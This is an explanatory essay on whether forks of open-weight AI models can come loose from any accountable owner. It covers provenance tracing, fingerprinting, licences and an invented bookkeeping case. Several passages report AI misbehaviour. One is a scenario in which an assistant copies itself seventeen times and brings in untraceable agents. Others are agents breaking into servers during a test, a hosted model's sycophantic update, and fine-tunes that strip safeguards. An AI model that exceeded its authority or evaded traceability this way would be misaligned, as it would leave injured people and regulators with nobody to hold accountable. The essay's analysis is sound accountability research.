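# Whether forks of open-source AI models can detach from accountable human owners

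## What a fork is and what it would mean for one to have no owner

A fork is a copy of a program's published code that somebody develops separately from the original project. People now fork AI models too. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others have put models online that anyone can download, change, rename and use to run a paid service without telling the company that made them. If the service harms a customer, the customer needs somebody to sue, and a regulator needs somebody it can order to stop. They can start looking for the person behind an ordinary business from the name on a register or an invoice, but a fork may have no such name attached. A small literature, much of it by lawyers and economists, goes further and argues that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) could come to have no accountable person behind it.

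### What gets copied

A trained model is stored as a set of large files containing its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. These models are often called "open source", but most come without the training data and training pipeline, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that "open-weight" is the accurate term for these. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models, produced the framework jointly.

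*Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that an organisation with only a model's weights can train the model further but cannot rebuild it with a different data mixture, training objective or architecture. A fork made from weights therefore starts as a complete copy of someone else's weights, which is the main reason anyone can hope to trace it.

Someone can also download a model and run it without permission, because the model still works if they ignore its licence. Osborne (2025), in *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, counts a model as open only if its architecture and parameters are public under a licence that permits use, study, modification and redistribution.

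A program has to load a model's weights and feed them input before they can do anything. In a service that acts on its own, the most important code is the agent framework, which repeatedly calls a model, passes its answers to tools such as email or a browser, and feeds the results back. A prominent example is OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code if they keep the copyright notice. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies agent platforms, reports more than 50 forks, rewrites and imitations within three months of OpenClaw's breakthrough early in 2026. The most prominent early ones were new programs in Python, Rust, Go or TypeScript that reproduced OpenClaw's design. Strictly speaking, those are not forks, because a fork copies released code or weights. The model is separate from the framework, and OpenClaw's users can choose which model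 it calls. One service may therefore combine a fork of one company's weights with a fork of another project's framework, under two licences and with two sets of original developers.

### How people change a model

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM that has 146 descendants. Eighteen are direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tunes. A fork's lineage is the chain of models it descends from, and in a tree like this one the original model may be several steps back.

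Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples, such as a few thousand sets of accounts. If W is one of the tables of numbers in the model, the fine-tuned table is W + Δ, where Δ holds the changes from the extra training. To save space, many people store Δ as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the full Δ has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of width 16 have about 131,000 in total. The person who did the training can publish just the thin tables in a small file, called an adapter, and leave users to download the base model separately.

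Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken safeguards even when no one intends it to. So when a fork misbehaves, the fault may lie with the company that released the original model or with someone who altered it later.

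Merging combines several fine-tunes of one base model. The simplest method adds their shifts to the base model's weights, W + aΔ₁ + bΔ₂, where a and b set how much of each shift to include. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) includes a test on publicly available adapters for eight tasks, all made for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A merged model has several parent models, possibly made by people who have never heard of one another.

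Developers usually compress a model by quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at four bits, small enough for many laptops. The compressed model has the same lineage, but a simple comparison of its file with the original will no longer show a match.

The last method copies no weights. Someone asks the old model many questions, collects its answers and trains a different model to reproduce them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights, and expressly excludes models that share only an architecture or code. By that rule, a model trained on another's outputs does not count as derived unless it also began as a copy of some model. The rule is narrow for an investigator, since the new model's behaviour still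 came from the old one, but it marks the limit of what the weights can show about a model's origin.

### Why nobody can recall an open model

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, cut off an abuser, change the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Because the copy runs on its holder's machine and does not need to contact the developer, the developer cannot shut it down or force anyone to accept a correction.

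Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month from Hugging Face, because everyone else's copies would still work even if OpenAI deleted its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that existing copies of open-weight models cannot all be rolled back.

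Developers have tried to withdraw models after releasing them. In 2024 researchers at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere. The following year Microsoft (2025) withdrew the code of VibeVoice, a speech generator, eleven days after releasing it, because it had found people using it in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. *ViPodspeak*, a fork by the GitHub user brenth82, has the stated aim of preserving VibeVoice after the removal and adds unofficial training code. Deleting a model from the main sites makes it harder for casual users to find, but does not remove the copies others have made.

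### The people behind a fork

Three roles matter in identifying who is responsible for a fork. The base developer first released the model or code. A modifier alters a released model, for example by fine-tuning it, and passes it on. The operator starts running a fork and controls its accounts, servers and instructions.

One organisation can fill all three roles. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a security test. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay by Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen, treats this as an easy case because OpenAI had both built the agents and set them to work. Forks divide these roles among different parties. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models tend to pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often in different countries, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm.

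Of the three, the operator is the hardest to hide. As *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes them, OpenClaw-type agents can install new skills and even rewrite their own code, but they still need keys to paid model services and passwords to user accounts. A company issued each of these credentials to someone. There are fewer records to trace when the operator runs an open-weight model on privately owned hardware, because no model provider has a customer record.

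Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, have a name for the link that an investigator is trying to establish. They call it thin identity: the tie between each action that an AI takes and some human principal, meaning a person on whose behalf it acts. They liken the task to the checks by which banks establish who their customers are. (Thick identity, their other term, concerns telling AI agents apart as actors with goals of their own. Somebody looking for a human defendant can leave it aside.)

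To show how the tie between an AI and an accountable owner can fail, Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to being responsible for the agent that approved the connection. No one in the story need have meant any harm. But everybody who makes or uses an AI runs some risk of liability, and Arbel and colleagues infer that each of them would prefer, other things being equal, that its actions be hard to trace. This is plausible, and it applies to careful people as well as dishonest ones. Their proposed remedy, a company that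 AIs run and identifiable humans own, would need changes in the law to work as they intend.

A court that knows the principal through thin identity may still find that the principal did nothing wrong. Without a principal, though, the court has nobody whose conduct it can examine.

### Where the idea of ownerless software came from

The idea of software without an owner is older than open-weight language models. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) pointed out that Bitcoin, unlike a bank, does not require users to identify themselves. A program that stored backup copies of people's data could therefore take payment in bitcoins, spend them on storage and processing, and keep running as a business without using any person's account. Bayern called this independently wealthy software. He thought an open-source developer might write the program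 to "seed" such a business, perhaps just for the technical challenge. He argued that the business could operate through a limited liability company (LLC, a US company form whose owners, called members, normally do not have to pay its debts) that had no members. He conceded that the software of the day probably could not respond to a lawsuit.

Cowen (2023), in *We're putting chatbots to work; that ought to be taxed*, predicted that much AI income would have no owner to whom the tax authorities could assign it, since agents were already creating further agents. He also suggested that people might give up ownership to avoid tax on an AI's earnings. Someone could program an AI, renounce it and go on using its services, or sell it to a shell corporation if simply renouncing it was not allowed. The column is short and speculative, and gives no example of anyone doing this. Leibo, Vezhnevets and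 colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, described an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They add that if its code came from open-source contributors around the world, an injured party might find no single person responsible for the code either.

### Four meanings of "detached"

These writers do not all have the same condition in mind, and whether a fork can "detach" depends heavily on which one is meant.

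A fork may be free of the base developer's control, as every downloaded copy is. This freedom is the purpose of open release. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the dangers of open models, say that use without central control is key to their benefits. Hugging Face (2026) says that governments can adapt an open-weight model to local data under their own laws and rely less on foreign-controlled computing services. Showing that the base developer cannot stop a fork does not show that nobody can. For example, a hospital that runs a fork on its own machines to keep patient records in the building is completely outside the developer's control, but it is just as answerable to its patients as before.

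A fork may have no identifiable operator. Pearson and Cowen call an agent "untethered" when there is "no meaningful or actionable way" to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. They think an agent can already become untethered in several ways. Someone may release it on purpose. Its creator may die, disappear, or be in a country such as North Korea that ordinary law does not reach. Someone may also fine-tune a model or merge it with another person's, so that identifying the original creator no longer settles who is responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), likewise accepts that agents sometimes act with no identifiable human responsible for them. She regards this as a break with two thousand years of practice, in which nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas*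 to the modern river, acted through human officeholders whom a court could find and question.

The evidence for untraceable operators is weaker than the list of routes suggests. Pearson and Cowen acknowledge that they assume untethered agents exist, and they allow that the law may in time resolve the cases with fine-tuned and merged models. Arbel and colleagues cite Deven Desai and Mark Riedl for the view that technical and commercial infrastructure already constrains troublesome agents substantially. A fork whose operator is unidentified may also still be under human control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They do include the developer's inability to trace misuse to its source, but a human is normally responsible for such misuse.

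A fork may have no legal owner, which is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody can find its owner. An open licence gives permission to use the weights but leaves the base developer with whatever rights it has in them, so the part that could be ownerless is the running business, with its accounts, contracts and money. Cowen's renounced bots and Bayern's company without members would both qualify if the law recognised those arrangements, but it may not. Pearson and Cowen note that others contest Bayern's argument, and they state that AI agents cannot legally hold assets today. Property law also has rules for assigning new owners to abandoned things, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) examines how they apply to autonomous AI.

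A fork may have nobody behind it who can pay or be punished, even when its paperwork is in order. Pearson and Cowen give the example of a shell company that is formally owned and traceable but still offers no real defendant. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after work by Steven Shavell. The threat of liability deters people only up to the value of what a court can take from them. Arbel and colleagues similarly concede that with thin identity, the principal, once found, may be dead, abroad or broke. Bayern stresses, however, that people often misunderstand what an LLC protects. It shields its members from the company's debts but does not excuse anyone from liability for their own wrongful acts, so there may still be someone to sue when the company has no assets.

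For an injured customer or a regulator, a fork is detached when it no longer has a usable link to a person or organisation that somebody can name, sue, order to stop or make to pay. This could happen if the operator is unknown, the owner is missing or the company behind the fork is empty. Independence from the base developer is not enough on its own to detach a fork.

### The bookkeeping case

An invented example shows how these conditions can overlap. An unnamed account on a model-sharing site downloads an open-weight model whose licence requires attribution, fine-tunes it on accounting work and reposts it labelled as MIT-licensed, without saying where it came from. Somebody then runs the fork as an online bookkeeping service through an LLC. The LLC holds $3,000, and the service takes in $900 a month and costs $650 to run. The service then makes an error that costs a customer $40,000.

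The relabelling, at least, is true to life. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face tend to drift from restrictive terms towards permissive ones as models pass from parent to child, at times contrary to the terms of the parent. Everything else about the case is open. The modifier and the operator might be one person or two strangers. The LLC's cash would cover 7.5 per cent of the loss, but that says nothing about the means of whoever set it up. To get any further, the customer's lawyer would have to find out:

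1. Which model did the unnamed account start from, and how could anyone prove it?
2. Did reposting the model as MIT breach the original licence, and who could enforce that licence?
3. Who opened the service's accounts with its web host, its payment processor and its other suppliers?
4. Does $900 a month really cover what the service costs, or is somebody quietly making up a shortfall?
5. Who owns the LLC, and who controls it in practice?
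6. Would the answer change if the business used one of the company forms that legislators have proposed for firms run by AI?
7. Does the base developer, the modifier or the operator owe the customer anything, and on what legal ground?
8. If the search turns up nobody, who can still shut the service down or seize the $3,000?

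## Tracing a fork to the model it came from

In the bookkeeping case, the customer's lawyer first needs to know which model the unnamed account started from, because that determines who the base developer was and whose licence governed the fork. It makes sense to begin with whatever the fork's publisher wrote down, which takes minutes to read and may be enough. Statistical tests become useful when the publisher wrote nothing or there is reason to doubt what they wrote.

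### What the publisher declared

A model's page on Hugging Face can have a model card, which is a document describing the model, and metadata fields. The base_model field is for naming the parent model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that this field is optional and that nobody verifies it.

Most publishers on Hugging Face don't declare a parent model. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found a usable declaration of a parent for 750,495 of them, or 29 per cent. They searched the tags first and then several fallback fields, so the low share doesn't result from checking only one place. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 29.6 per cent of 1,922,385 models, from the base_model tag alone. A few months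 after the February count, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on the site in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*.

A blank parent field is weak evidence of concealment. Some of the other 71 per cent of models were trained from scratch and have no parent to declare. Many other publishers are short of time. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who release models and found that 65.7 per cent blamed time pressure for gaps in their documentation, while only 10.5 per cent mentioned proprietary concerns such as keeping the base model secret.

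If the field is blank, the text of the card may still help. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on models whose parents were already known, using cards without their metadata block. It extracted every model name from the remaining text and ranked the names by order of appearance. The list included the right parent in 54.3 per cent of cases, nearly always as the first name. The rate is probably lower among publishers who would rather not disclose the parent. A model may also have no card, though estimates of how often this happens differ widely. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67 per cent of models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60 per cent have none.

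Papers and code are worth reading too. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) reconstructs the models and datasets behind seven well-documented releases, with 9,112 links in all. Only 7.3 per cent of the links appeared solely in Hugging Face cards, while 23.5 per cent appeared only in training code and 30.5 per cent only in papers and technical reports. An anonymous bookkeeping fork will not come with a technical report, but its publisher may have left a code repository somewhere.

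### The files beside the weights

A model's weights usually come with a configuration file, which lists dimensions such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The most common loading software cannot build the model without it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) studied these files for 317,133 language models. The first line of its sample file, from a hobbyist's model called rockchatbot, contains the name of the parent model, Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. Someone who rewrites a model card may not think to edit this line.

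Adapters are even easier to trace, because their configuration files normally have a field for the base model's name. Wei and colleagues used this field as one of their sources. Adapters were the largest group in their network, at 270,177 models.

When the file contains no name, its dimensions and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes, can narrow the search, but neither can prove descent. OpenLLaMA has the same dimensions as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently. Bin Adil and Aamir keep it in their reference database to identify tests that mistake one for the other. A developer can also reuse a tokenizer without reusing any weights. A mismatch doesn't rule out descent either, because someone modifying a model can add or remove layers. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, has 48 layers, while its parent has 32.

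### Comparing the weights

If both models are available to download, an investigator can compare their weights directly. The cheapest measure is cosine similarity. Write the weights of the two models as long lists x and y. Then

cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²),

which is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the score stays near 1. Bin Adil and Aamir report 0.9998 for one light fine-tune of Llama 2. Compression does not change much either: a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

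Their program, modelDNA, combines this measure with three others, including how the spread of the attention weights changes from layer to layer. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and finishes in about two minutes. It converts the four measures into a probability and reports a match at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports only that the evidence is suggestive. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models with documented parents and on 107 pairings of unrelated models. It picked the right parent all 13 times and raised no false alarms. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66. The sample is small, and they ask readers to take the result as "no errors at this scale".

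Given a merged model's weights y and its parents' weights xᵢ, one can estimate each parent's proportion αᵢ by finding the values that add up to one and best satisfy y ≈ Σαᵢxᵢ. For a merge whose maker had published the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Their program still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were almost identical. The method also needs a list of candidate parents, and gives misleading proportions if the list omits the real ones.

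Tracing is harder when a model's structure has changed. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR, which has extra layers. Other measures work better after some alterations. *SELF* (2025) reports fingerprint distances under 13 for models that had undergone large-scale fine-tuning, and any distance under 24 counts as related. It also identified merged models and pruned ones, in which the parts that contribute least have been deleted. An older measure based on weights missed some of the fine-tuned models.

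### Testing whether two models trained independently

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated models can be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing only whether two models could have started training from separate sets of random numbers.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The order of the units means nothing. It is an accident of the random numbers with which training began, and fine-tuning leaves every unit where it was. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the partners sit in the same positions. With h units, and dᵢ for the gap in position between unit i and its partner, the score is

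r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)).

The value of r is 1 if every unit pairs with its own counterpart and close to 0 if the models were trained independently, because the partners then land in random positions. The distribution of r under random pairing is known exactly, so the test can convert r into a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the models were unrelated. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

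Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models that share the Llama-7B design, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, many too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was further trained on 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

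The exact p-values hold only if the two models have the same design and nobody has deliberately rewritten the weights. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for other cases. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. It also worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1-8B in the pruned Llama 3.2-3B.

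All of these weight comparisons miss a model trained only on another model's answers. A match shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first. Two fine-tunes of one parent will also match each other, so the investigator has to work out the order from release dates or other evidence.

### When only the answers are available

A business that runs a fork on its own server may never publish the weights. An investigator can then only send the fork questions and study the replies.

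*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent and counts how often both produce the same next token. The test then repeats the count with control models in place of the possible parent. The controls are similar in purpose but known not to be ancestors of the suspect. To count as a descendant, the suspect has to agree with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

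In an invented example, the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. The difference is 0.14, more than six times its standard error of about 0.022, and a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. With ten controls there are ten such comparisons and more chances of a fluke, so the threshold has to be stricter. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on.

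Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models and report that 90 to 95 per cent of the test's matches were right (its precision) and that it found 80 to 90 per cent of true parents (its recall). *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a later rerun on 176 models, in which the test found 146 of 160 true pairs (91.25 per cent) and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

These are good figures for a test that needs no access to the weights, but they come from ordinary public models whose makers were not trying to defeat it. Nikolić and colleagues say that heavy retraining can hide a real parent and that two unrelated models built on similar data can look like relatives. Zhu and colleagues report that, by one measure, the outputs of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differ more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two independently trained models differ from each other. Controls reduce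 this problem but don't remove it. It would also be hard to run a thousand random prompts through a service like the bookkeeping one, which may accept only invoices and return only finished accounts.

Developers who recorded the order of their training texts can use a stronger test. Language models memorize texts seen late in training slightly better than those seen early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) therefore tests whether a suspect model predicts the developer's training texts better the later they came in training. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, an unrelated model could match that order only by chance. Across more than 40 fine-tunes of two open model families, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. In three of the weakest cases, further training had also made the model markedly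 worse at predicting ordinary text.

The same test suggests that even a declaration made in good faith can be wrong. One much-studied model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, seems to have been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The method requires knowing the order of the training data, which most developers do not publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. They also tested two versions that use text alone, without querying the model. One needed several hundred thousand tokens of text. The other needed only a few hundred, but the developer would have to repeat part of the original training, and most of the experiments used very small models.

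A model's answers can also reveal copying that leaves no trace in the weights. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for detecting models trained on another model's outputs. The method's accuracy falls when the operator changes how the model runs, but it still outperforms the older methods it was compared with.

### Fingerprints planted before release

Developers can make tracing easier by adding a mark to a model before releasing it. The best-developed proposal is *OML* (2024), which began as a white paper for Sentient, a cryptocurrency and AI startup. OML (open, monetizable and loyal) has the developer train the model to give odd, specific answers to a set of secret questions. Companies that want to host the model sign a licence and promise to report every use. Testers then ask public services the secret questions. If a service gives the expected answer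 and there is no record of that use, the host has broken its licence and loses a deposit.

In *OML*, a talk on the proposal, Cheng reports planting 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without measurable loss on standard tests. A model counts as a derivative if it gives the planted answers to enough of the questions. A few matches are enough if unrelated models would rarely give those answers. For example, if an unrelated model would give each secret answer once in a thousand tries, independently, its chance of getting exactly three right out of ten is about one in eight million.

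The marks survive some changes better than others. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks still worked after compression and that most models kept them through further fine-tuning. *EverTracer* (2025) found that pruning weakened the marks but left them usable as evidence, and it treats merging as a way marks can disappear. Cheng notes that the scheme fails if the secret pairs leak, cannot detect private use, and offers no way to take a model back from a host that cheats.

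The signed licence matters more than the mark for tracing an anonymous fork. The mark shows that a service is using the model, but the developer learns who is responsible only because the host signed the licence. The developer can't identify someone this way if they got the model from an unofficial repost, because they never signed it.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later, an anonymous group or person called HonestAGI claimed in an analysis posted on GitHub that the model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

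HonestAGI had two main pieces of evidence. It measured how the spread of the attention weights varied from layer to layer in each model, and the two patterns had a correlation of 0.927. It also found a copyright line in Huawei's published code naming "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day. The lab said it had not made the model by further training another manufacturer's model, and pointed to its own design innovations and its use of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

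The copyright line is good evidence that some code came from Alibaba, and Huawei's reply is consistent with that. It is weak evidence about the weights, since anyone can load independently trained weights with borrowed code. The 0.927 correlation is more relevant, but it is less striking than it sounds. Bin Adil and Aamir note that unrelated models commonly score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure, and that people argued over the figure for days before anyone made that comparison. HonestAGI reported scores above 0.9 for models known to be related, which puts Pangu just inside the suspicious range. No neutral party could rerun the numbers. The suspicion was reasonable on this evidence, but HonestAGI had not proved it.

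### False alarms among thousands of candidates

HonestAGI compared Pangu with one suspected parent. An investigator with no suspect might try every base model, and across that many comparisons even a very accurate test will produce false matches.

Wei and colleagues counted 61,386 base models in their network. The answer-only test in *Witness Overlap* wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 2,400. If that rate held for all 61,386 candidates, one true parent among them would come with about 26 false ones:

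61,385 / 2,400 ≈ 25.6 false matches.

The test finds the true parent 91 per cent of the time, but only about one match in 29 would be correct. A lawyer who picked a name from the list of matches would almost certainly accuse the wrong developer. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single error in 2,400, and the true error rate could produce anywhere from about one false match to about 140.

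Now suppose the configuration file and tokenizer rule out all but 40 candidates and the true parent is one of them. The expected number of false matches drops to 39/2,400, or 0.016, and a match is right about 98 per cent of the time. That percentage may be lower in practice, because the remaining candidates resemble the fork more than most models do. The drop in false matches is a good reason to read the files before running any tests.

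The other remedy is to demand stronger evidence. To keep the risk of any false match at 5 per cent across 61,386 candidates, each comparison needs a p-value below 0.05/61,386, or about 8 in 10 million. Zhu and colleagues and Kuditipudi and colleagues both obtained p-values far below that for most related models. modelDNA has been tested too few times to show whether it is that reliable. It made no errors in 107 trials, but its true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent, which would produce some 1,700 false matches in a search of this size.

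Some tests include the correction. One version of the test by Nikolić and colleagues picks the candidate most similar to the suspect, then requires it to beat all the other candidates as well as the controls. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a short list of ancestors with a stated level of confidence. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the list included both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 names.

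### What the name of the ancestor leaves open

The bookkeeping customer's lawyer has to prove two things. One is that the reposted model descends from the original. Both sets of weights are public, so an expert can download them and compare them using the independence test. If the account only fine-tuned the model, the result should be close to conclusive. Relabelling the model as MIT-licensed doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't affect the test.

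The other is that the bookkeeping service runs this fork. Here the expert has only the service's answers, which also depend on the operator's instructions and accounting software. The original model, the fork and other fine-tunes of the same parent tend to answer alike, so the expert may be able to tell that the service runs one of them but not which one. A copy of the files on the service's server would show which model it runs. To get that copy by court order, the lawyer needs somebody to serve the order on.

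Even a perfect match identifies only the model a fork came from. These tests do not reveal who uploaded the fork or who pays for the server, and the base developer may not know who runs a given copy. An identifier attached to the running agent might reveal this, but the weights do not contain one. The lawyer would therefore still have no one to sue for the $40,000.

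## What the licence requires and whether it can be enforced

Once an expert has matched a fork to its ancestor, the customer's lawyer can read the ancestor's licence, which could help in two ways. Someone who complied with it may have left a name in the fork's files, and a breach may give someone the power to act against the people who distribute or run the fork. How much the licence helps in either way depends on its terms, and developers of open-weight models now use many different licences.

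### What the current licences require

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that developers also use for models. The French developer Mistral chose Apache 2.0 for the family of models it announced in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Some licences add conditions aimed at large companies to the MIT text, including Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) and the licence that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI wrote for its Kimi K3 model in 2026. Meta drafted its own agreement for Llama 4, reproduced in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025). Responsible AI licences (RAIL) permit most uses but ban a list of harmful ones. The table uses CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022.

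| Licence | What must go with a copy | What a service must display | What it bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Copyright notice and licence text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Apache 2.0 | Licence text, existing notices and a mark on each changed file | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistral's modified MIT | Attribution notice and licence text | Nothing | All use by companies with revenue above $20 million in the previous month |
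| Kimi K3 | Copyright notice and licence text | "Kimi K3", above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Unlawful use; commercial use without a separate agreement by model-hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million in 12 months |
| Llama 4 | The agreement, a notice file and "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name | "Built with Llama" | Uses on Meta's list; all use by companies that had over 700 million monthly users at release, unless Meta agrees |
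| OpenRAIL-M | Licence text, existing notices, a mark on changed files and the use bans as binding terms | Nothing | Listed uses, such as giving medical advice |

Meta lists prohibited uses in a separate document, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, starting with illegal activities such as terrorism and the exploitation of children. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes that Meta also does not license its multimodal Llama 4 models to people or companies based in the EU, though they may be end users of products that contain the models.

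Developers change their terms from one release to the next. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* for the earlier Kimi K2 added only the display rule, and K3 added the rule for hosting businesses. Mistral released its Large 4 model in October 2026 under another licence, which allows free use unless the user sells model hosting, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo in December, and KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes it as more generous than its name suggests but not open source. The lawyer therefore needs the licence text that came with the version the account copied.

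### Whose name a licence preserves

None of the licences in the table requires the person running a model to register or give a name. The MIT licence requires copies to keep the copyright notice, which normally identifies the base developer. Someone who fine-tunes the model may add their own notice but doesn't have to. The Apache licence requires people to mark the files they change, but the mark doesn't have to include a name, so an anonymous account can comply. The labels "Built with Llama" and "Kimi K3" name the ancestor model, which an expert may be able to work out from the weights anyway.

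The notice duties under MIT and Apache also apply only to people who pass on copies. A company that keeps the weights on its own server and sells the model's answers passes on no copies, so it doesn't have to credit anybody. The Llama 4 licence does cover services that contain the model, and OpenRAIL-M counts hosting a model for others as distributing it. Moonshot's display rule also covers services, but only those of very large companies, which anyone could already find. The bookkeeping service takes in $900 a month, so its revenue would have to grow about 22,000-fold to reach the rule's $20 million threshold.

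Meta collects names through a download form rather than through the licence's terms. To download Llama 4 from Meta's page on Hugging Face, users must enter their full legal name, date of birth and the name of their organisation, if any. The form could help identify someone who modified the model if that person filled it in honestly. Like the signed licence in the OML scheme, it can't identify people who got the model from a repost.

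### How licence terms disappear

Laufer and colleagues found a drift towards permissive licences in 320,065 links between parent and child models. In 15 per cent of them, about 48,000, the child had a different licence from its parent. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it bans sexually explicit uses. Developers who replace it most often choose Apache or MIT, which have neither rule. Some of these changes are legitimate, since a company can release its own derivatives on new terms.

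*Economies of Open Intelligence* shows that models with acceptable-use policies have taken a growing share of downloads from models with unrestricted licences. Users of original models are therefore getting more restrictive terms, while people who modify the models tend to remove those terms.

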